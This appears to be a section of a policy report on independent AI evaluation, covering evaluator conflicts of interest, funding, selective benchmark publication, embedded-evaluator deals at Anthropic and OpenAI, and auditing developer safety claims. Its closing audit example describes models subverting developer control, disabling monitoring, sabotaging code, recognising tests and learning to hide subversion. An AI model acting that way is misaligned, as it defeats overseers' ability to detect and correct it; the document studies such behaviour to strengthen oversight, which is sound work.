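Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members have many of the ties that its standard should prevent. He traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through the charities they support, to many of the Forum's twelve member organisations. He also finds people moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel about an environmental evaluator with similar links to BP and Shell.

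His test of independence, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He believes the Forum's members may fail it. His diagram of these ties links to primary sources, though he used AI extensively to make it and invites corrections. It shows that the ties exist, but he doesn't claim they changed any particular result.

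After people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, he published a second critique in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). In it, he imagines an evaluator who used to run an AI company and gave his shares to his sister. Their father, an investor in the company, also funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

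His objection about employment is the best documented. The checklist asks about people who work for the developer at the same time as they evaluate it, but not about those who have just left, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
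- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

In the first example, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's disclosure section, so METR had told readers about the talks even though AEF-1's question didn't require it to. The Forum could fix this gap by adding past jobs and pending offers to the checklist.

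His objection about family ties is similar. AEF-1 covers shares owned by a spouse, partner or dependant, but the hypothetical sister is none of these. The Forum could include siblings and parents, but it would still have to exclude some relatives, and evaluators may not know what their family members own.

A rival developer's influence is harder to judge. AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named the AI company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, and if it still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing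 product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares. These steps reduce the personal gain from a favourable result. But a charity that holds AI shares will have more money to give to evaluators if the shares rise, so moving them doesn't remove the tie completely. Bak-Coleman answers that the problem lies in the overall structure and in how the public sees it, whatever any individual intends.

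Disclosure rules can't solve the problem of future access, because an evaluator that declares its hope of testing the next model still has that hope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights before a review starts, which makes it harder for the developer to restrict access after a worrying discovery. Such an agreement protects only the current review. Protecting the next one would require an agreement that covers several models, or having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

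### Two arrangements compared

The table applies AEF-1's main conditions to METR's pilot assessment of four developers and to Accenture's work for Anthropic. METR's assessment is complete, but Accenture's work was only recently announced, so some of the gaps for Accenture may close.

| Condition | METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Accenture at Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | METR is a separate nonprofit and took no fee | Accenture is a separate company, but Anthropic pays it directly |
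| Conflicts of interest | METR published an AEF-1 checklist, which left out one contributor's recent job at OpenAI | Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code; a reader would also need to know about its staff's ties |
| Judgement | METR wrote the report and stated whether redactions affected its conclusions | A reader would need to know who settles the methods and the final wording |
| Access | Developers supplied access and tokens | No standard defines what embedded evaluators may see |
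| Time and resources | A four-week assessment window | At least $1 billion from each company over five years |
| Transparency | A public report | No standard defines what embedded evaluators must report |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Working with four companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them, although each can still decline to take part again.

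METR's arrangement is stronger on payment and disclosure. Accenture should have far more time and money, which would help it find problems that a four-week assessment might miss. AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid Accenture's use of Claude Code, but the Forum's terms for embedded evaluators would rule the firm out if that use counts as "significant" business. The Forum published those terms on the same day Anthropic announced the deal.

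### Ways to pay an evaluator

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Work can start without a new institution | The evaluator may fear losing a client | Anthropic and Accenture |
| A pooled fund | No single developer pays the evaluator | Developers can stop contributing if the fund is voluntary | Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund |
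| A levy | Companies can't withdraw their money after a bad result | It needs a law and a body to set the fees | US oversight of company auditors |
| Government | The evaluator needs no money from developers | Budgets, politics and national interests can affect the work | AISI and CAISI |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators can start quickly and charge nothing | Grants are unpredictable, and donors may own AI shares | Many safety nonprofits |
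| The user | The payer usually wants an accurate answer | Each user may wait for another to pay, and may keep the result private | An insurer that commissions a test |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Based on the spending figures they used in 2025, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and a nonprofit with no stake in the results would run it. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial funding.

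A fund that relies on goodwill is vulnerable even with good legal protection. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, through a trust that it can't revoke. The trust began with $130 million to cover six years. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee, which AI companies would pay into a fund whose administrators choose the evaluator. A developer could object to a choice because of a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not pick the replacement. In the United States, public companies must already pay towards the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992.

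Their proposal also reserves money for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. This part most resembles Gujarat's back-checks. Evaluators would earn their fee by completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer probably does more for independence than finding another source of funding. British financial regulators can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. This arrangement may protect the review's independence better than a pooled fund that lets each developer choose its evaluator from a list.

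### Excluding people with ties

Strict rules on conflicts of interest could also exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues describe the supply of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff. A rule against anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years might produce a team that has no conflicts but knows little about how to get a model's best performance. Such a team could miss a dangerous ability that a team with conflicts would have found.

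The same paper also cites concerns that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and have similar ideas about AI risk, so a team drawn entirely from this group may overlook the same dangers. A comment on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an online critique of evaluators' closeness to developers, replies that such movement of staff is common in regulation, which makes it less surprising but doesn't address the concern.

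The rule for handling an evaluator's ties to a developer should depend on the kind of tie. Someone who owns shares in the developer can sell them or work on another evaluation, so excluding shareholders does little harm. A past job at the developer can't be undone, and the knowledge gained there may be the reason to hire the person. The evaluator could disclose that job and let the former employee advise on the harness and elicitation, while colleagues without such ties decide what the results mean. The heart specialists' rule works in a similar way.

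Evaluators can also take turns. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to move on from a developer after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. A new team is less likely to have grown close to the developer's staff, but it has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, which is expensive when a new model may appear within months. Replacing only part of the team at a time would preserve more of that knowledge.

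Training more evaluators would make all these rules easier to apply. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. In some of those tests, analysts don't know which cases are real. An AI evaluator could be asked to find a hidden fault in a model that the testers already know about. People from other fields could then show their skill without having worked for a developer.

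## Separating the production of results from their publication

Results from an evaluator with no ties to the developer can still mislead the public if the developer chooses which ones appear. Suppose an independent institute tests 27 versions of Model M on LedgerFix and grades every answer accurately, but the developer publishes only the highest score. Each step was honest, but the published score is very probably too high.

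### How selection raises a score

If the 27 versions are equally good and would each solve 62% of all such bookkeeping tasks, but each takes its own random set of 500 tasks, their scores vary around 62% with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The highest score falls below a given level only if all 27 scores do. If one score has probability F of falling below that level, the highest score has probability F²⁷. The average highest score calculated from this formula is about two standard errors above the true 62%, or roughly 66%.

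| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Average excess on LedgerFix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.3 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.4 points |

The usual margin of error doesn't account for picking the best of several scores. A single score has a 2.5% chance of being so high that its whole 95% interval lies above the true value. For the best of 27 scores, the chance is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about half.

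The excess is smaller if all the versions are tested on the same 500 tasks, because an easy set raises every score together. If the correlation between the versions' scores is 0.8, the excess falls to about 1.9 points.

Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner is likely to be one of the better ones. If true ability varied as much between versions as luck does, the best of 27 would score about 2.8 standard errors above the average version, and about half of that lead would come from ability. The developer could remove the part due to luck by running the winner on fresh tasks and publishing that score instead.

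A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose Models M and N are equally good overall and are tested on 20 benchmarks. Chance alone will put Model M ahead on about ten of them, and a launch table with only those ten would show Model M ahead on every benchmark listed.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a handful of companies could test several versions privately and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

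The same companies also received more of the data from the contests, from which a developer can learn what voters like. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related test. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they also had a stake in its rules.

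LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that private testing was open to every provider and helped developers find the version people preferred. It said it published a score only for the version a developer released, so nobody could simply advertise their best test result. It also objected that the researchers' simulation of selection treated the versions as equally good, when some are better than others.

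That last objection is fair, but the winning score still includes some luck until new votes replace the ones used to pick the winner. Llama 4 also exposed a weakness in LMArena's policy. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

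A leaderboard could keep private testing and still avoid most of the distortion. It would have to publish how many versions each developer tried, and calculate the public score only from votes cast after the developer had chosen a version.

### How statistical offices guard a release

Governments have an interest in when a bad unemployment figure appears and how the announcement describes it. The European Statistics Code of Practice therefore gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for the content and timing of releases. The office announces dates and times in advance, gives all users the figures at the same time, and must limit, control and publicise any early access.

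British producers of official statistics normally announce the exact release date at least four weeks ahead and publish at 9:30 a.m. Their rules have allowed ministers and officials to see many figures up to 24 hours early, but the Office for National Statistics ended this for its own statistics in 2017. Even brief early access can lead to leaks. In June 2018, President Trump had already seen the monthly US jobs figures when he tweeted, about an hour before their release, that he was looking forward to them. Traders took this as a hint of good news.

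Control of the text matters because a government can otherwise obscure a bad figure with a favourable summary. Ministers can still comment, but in a separate statement. The British regulator also intervenes when people use official figures misleadingly, and *Think TQV* draws on this practice.

For model launches, the rule about the text would be the easiest to copy. The evaluator would write and publish its own report, and the developer could publish a reply. Equal access would also be simple to provide by putting the full results online at the same time as the launch table, so customers and rival researchers could check a claim the day it appears.

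Announcing publication dates in advance is harder for AI evaluations than for official statistics such as inflation, because developers keep launch dates secret and often move them. Developers could instead give the evaluator a list of planned tests before the first run, and agree that every result on the list will be published on launch day or within a fixed number of days. The agreement should also say what happens if the developer cancels the launch, because the developer could then withhold the test results too.

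Banning a developer from seeing results before publication would do harm, because it needs to learn of a dangerous weakness in time to fix it. It also needs to check the draft for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The useful parts of the statistical rule are the time limit and the record of who saw the draft. The evaluator could also list the changes the developer requested.

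### The embedded arrangements of 2026

Control over publication became a practical dispute when developers began to admit embedded evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Anthropic in promising to admit them. Negotiations over publication were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October.

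OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, dispute resolution, employee discussions and publication, but the terms differ between the four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of the agreements. Six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors.

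The table compares the five arrangements. Many of the details come from the announcements quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Others come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

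| Arrangement | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute them in public |
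| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of its monitoring, is agreed in outline | OpenAI's general terms provide for discussions with researchers and engineers as each evaluation requires | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
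| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Publishes findings as the work proceeds |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

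METR's work at Anthropic has the broadest scope, but it excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR team is also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

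Apollo can examine relevant code, data and training records, and can query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose its intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data simply because it looks bad.

METR has less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It sets its own priorities within the chosen training run but can't choose a different one. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI called the scope "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such an assessment.

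An evaluator's findings depend partly on whom it can interview, and an engineer who noticed a fault may not be on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, says that if an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, an employee with a complaint about management might well stay silent.

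Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from an engineer's faulty memory. It also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the only evidence is what someone said.

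**Redaction.** METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's terms at OpenAI both allow the evaluator to tell readers how redactions affected the report. This right is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction removed a detail or a finding. Still, if OpenAI redacts the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions, the public has to take that conclusion on trust.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of rights for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier, so it can publish its conclusions only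 if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

### Measured against the Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September, which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, offers a benchmark for these terms. It asks that evaluators have full editorial control over what they publish and that developers limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. It calls for redactions to be time-limited and made only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to a company's board.

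The letter asks for evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. It also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions.

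METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to this but fall short on architecture, which the letter doesn't exempt. Apollo's right to explain its limitations fits the letter's demand for transparency about access, but OpenAI's approved list and attestation rule are hard to reconcile with candid conversations and full editorial control. Goodfire has a different kind of role. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

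A developer could reasonably dispute some of the letter's demands. One reason for a narrower pilot is that each additional outsider with an employee's access could leak information. An evaluator that works at several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. These risks justify security rules and redaction of technical details better than company control over whom the evaluator may interview.

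### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's terms were much narrower. By her reading, only two of the four organisations could talk to employees, and none could see the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems with each other. She argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots.

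Some of the evaluators seem to share parts of this view. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had called for access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

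OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they can use a set process to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims.

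The disagreement sharpened in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the entire scope of the evaluation as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen of OpenAI said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were under way. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

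Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how restrictive the terms are in practice. A list of requests, with the date and outcome of each, would answer much of that question. Apollo's right to explain its limitations should let it publish something similar in its final reports.

Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the pilot and calls the four organisations credible. He also thinks the pilot plausibly meets a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI signed in September. The terms may still be good enough for some questions. Apollo could find that one training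 run rewarded deception without reading anyone's Slack messages, but it could hardly establish that deception never occurred across the company's internal use of its models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees to feel safe talking to them. On 8 October 2026 three former OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had fired them the week before. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, when they examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident.

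The researchers gave these accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes, he said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.
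- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had previously needed the access for her work, she said, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the company's 9 October statement that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The statement also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in an open letter to the company's safety bodies. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken policies more than once, and that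 the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, and privacy limits what it can say about former staff. But an employer that wanted to discourage staff from contacting evaluators could give the same explanation, and vague reasons would deter them more effectively.

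Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR has not come true. METR was among the four organisations OpenAI admitted in November, and OpenAI had said in its October statement that it was finalising such contracts. The researchers also worried that colleagues would become afraid to talk, which is harder to check. Evaluators could ask employees about this in confidential interviews, though OpenAI would first have to approve which of its employees they interviewed.

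With written rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, an employee who followed them could show that a disclosure was authorised, and the company could show which rule a dismissed employee had broken.

### Letting third parties publish the launch scores

Embedded evaluators mostly examine safety, while the figures most readers see are the benchmark scores in a launch announcement. Under one proposal, an outside body would produce those scores instead of the developer. At least a week before release, the developer would give this body access to a nearly final version of the model and a list of tests to run. The body would use standard methods and publish the results at launch. If the developer also wanted its own harness used, the body would run the tests both ways and report both scores.

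The main benefit would be consistency, because a single body could keep the test conditions the same and mark any change clearly. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI used a set of 477 from o3-mini onwards. Anthropic has also changed the tools and the number of runs from one release to the next. A single body could also run one company's private test on rival models and publish the scores without revealing the questions.

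The work would be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six effort levels in two harnesses, cost about $357,000 for one model on one benchmark, and a launch table may include dozens of benchmarks. Running each test at only one or two settings would cost less, but a developer could then complain that the body had chosen the wrong ones.

A week may also be too short, especially if technical failures force the tester to repeat runs. The developer may release a different version from the one tested, as OpenAI did with o3, and it is difficult to prove that two versions are the same. A practical answer would be to publish provisional scores at launch and repeat the most important tests on the public version within a few weeks. This would delay reliable figures but not the launch.

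The secret test questions and hazardous answers would have to stay confidential, as would the model's existence until its launch. The body's staff would know how strong a new model was before investors did, so they would need rules on early access to results like those of a statistical office, including a ban on trading in the companies concerned.

Even if an outside body published the results, a developer could still select favorable ones. If it can choose the tests after trying them privately, it can leave out the ones on which its model does badly. It could also submit 27 versions of the model and launch the one that scores best. The body would need to fix a core list of tests for every developer and publish the number of versions it had tested. It should also publish the core results even if the developer dislikes them.

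Developers might refuse to take part, because they can currently choose the most flattering conditions for the results in their launch tables. Car makers also objected when Euro NCAP began publishing crash-test ratings in 1997. They claimed that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo did so a few months later. Manufacturers now cooperate because a good rating sells cars. This precedent is encouraging, but a car stays on sale for years and a model may be replaced within months, so a rating would have less time to influence buyers.

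The case for outside publication is strongest for the few tests that many buyers rely on, and for results near a threshold that affects whether a model is released. Developers could continue to publish other scores themselves. A cheaper first step would be for developers to agree on shared methods for public benchmarks, though each company would still decide which of its results to publish.

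## Auditing an evaluation claim

Developers draw conclusions from test results, and those conclusions can be wrong even if an outside body produced and published every score. Anthropic, for example, argues in its published risk reports that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is very low. No single test can confirm a claim like that, so someone has to examine the whole argument, including evidence the public can't see.

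An auditor examines a claim, such as "we tested Model M's safeguards fully before release", whereas an evaluator running LedgerFix measures something, such as how many faulty accounts Model M can correct. The auditor starts with criteria for what would make the claim true, gathers evidence for and against it, and publishes a conclusion with a stated level of confidence. The evidence may include new evaluations, interviews, internal records and checks that the developer ran its tests as described.

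Some papers use "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) reserves "audit" for checking what a system does, usually after its release, and uses "assurance" for a more cooperative examination that also covers how people built and managed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes both in an audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

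Accountants offer two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are fairly stated in all important respects. This gives high confidence but not certainty, because auditors check samples and can miss a clever fraud. For limited assurance, they do less work, mostly questioning managers and looking for inconsistent figures. They word this conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts were materially wrong.

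Suppose a developer claims that it ran 12 planned safety tests before releasing Model M. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the safety team and look for contradictions in its summary. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also need the original logs, check the dates and the model version, and probably rerun some of the tests. Both auditors could truthfully report finding no problems, so a reader needs to know how thoroughly each one checked.

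### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers. The dates in the last column are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information about it | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Now |
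| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper technical access, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; the inner workings of every model, training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
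| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Very little, though unknown methods of evasion remain possible | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. Higher levels also cover more of the company. A careful three-week test of Model M reveals little about a stronger model that the developer's staff already use internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part of a company's work as if it represented the whole.

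They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. Several of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

The levels are useful shorthand, but none corresponds to a numerical probability that the conclusion is right. Each level also combines features of an audit that can vary independently. For example, an auditor might spend six months at a company and interview nobody. Readers should therefore check what the auditor saw and did as well as the level on the cover.

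### Working through one claim

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI is organised around claims about whether models subvert the company's control. One claim of this type is "strong evaluations do not elicit subversion". Suppose Model M's developer makes that claim and an auditor examines it. The procedure and numbers below are invented.

The auditor and developer first agree on what the terms in the claim mean. Subversion might include switching off monitoring, sabotaging code or secretly altering the training of a successor. An evaluation might count as strong if it gives the model realistic opportunities for subversion and catches most models known to be subversive. The claim must also specify a model version and a period. OpenAI likewise wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test setup was designed for. Agreeing on the criteria before testing prevents the developer from redefining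 subversion after a bad result.

The next step is to list what the claim depends on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that developers can't yet justify many of them. This claim depends on four:

- The tests produced no confirmed case of subversion.
- The model didn't behave well only because it recognised the tests.
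- The tests would have caught a subversive model.
- The tested version is the one in use.

To estimate the rate of subversion, the auditor runs 3,000 varied attempts and finds none. By the rule of three, the true rate in situations like these is probably below 0.1%. To check whether the model recognized that it was being tested, the auditor reads its reasoning and, if the developer allows it, measures signs of test recognition in its internal activity. To check whether the tested model is the one in use, the auditor compares the tested copy with the one that staff and customers use.

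The third assumption is the hardest to support. Redwood Research describes two ways to support it: check whether the model can fool the tests, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests catch it. A post on its blog argues that neither method currently gives strong support.

Suppose the auditor plants subversive behaviour in 20 altered copies of Model M, and the tests detect it in 18. The 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%. If Model M itself then passes the tests, a reader who saw a 10% chance that it was subversive could lower that estimate to about 1% assuming a 90% detection rate, or about 3% assuming 70%. This calculation assumes that the tests never flag a model that isn't subversive. It also assumes that planted behaviour is as hard to detect as behaviour that arises in training, which may be wrong.

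Training records can provide evidence that is unavailable from tests of the finished model. Apollo Research argues that such tests won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. It wants outsiders to examine earlier checkpoints, the rewards used in training and the developer's response to warning signs. If an early checkpoint of Model M tried to disable its monitoring, and the developer then trained away the visible signs, the finished model might have learned either to stop trying or to hide its attempts.

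One confirmed case of subversion in a strong evaluation would show that the claim is false. Other findings would only leave it unsupported. If the tests missed 15 of the 20 altered copies, for instance, they were not strong by the agreed criteria, but Model M might still be perfectly obedient. An auditor should distinguish these outcomes because the developer needs to fix the model if the claim is false, but the tests if it is only unsupported.

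Missing evidence limits the conclusion in a similar way:

| What the developer withholds | The most the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Strong evaluations did not elicit subversion from the version in use during the stated period |
| Training records | The finished model showed no subversion in the tests, but it may have learned to hide it |
| Written reasoning and internal activity | The model behaved well in the tests, but it may have recognised them |
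| Access to the version in use | The tested copy behaved well, but the version in use may differ |
| Permission to make altered copies | The tests found no subversion, but nobody knows how much they would miss |

Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need either qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. Otherwise a developer could protect a doubtful claim by withholding the evidence against it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason.

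### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are audits in substance because they start with a developer's claim and reach a conclusion about it. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the claim. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6 but considered several of the supporting arguments weak.

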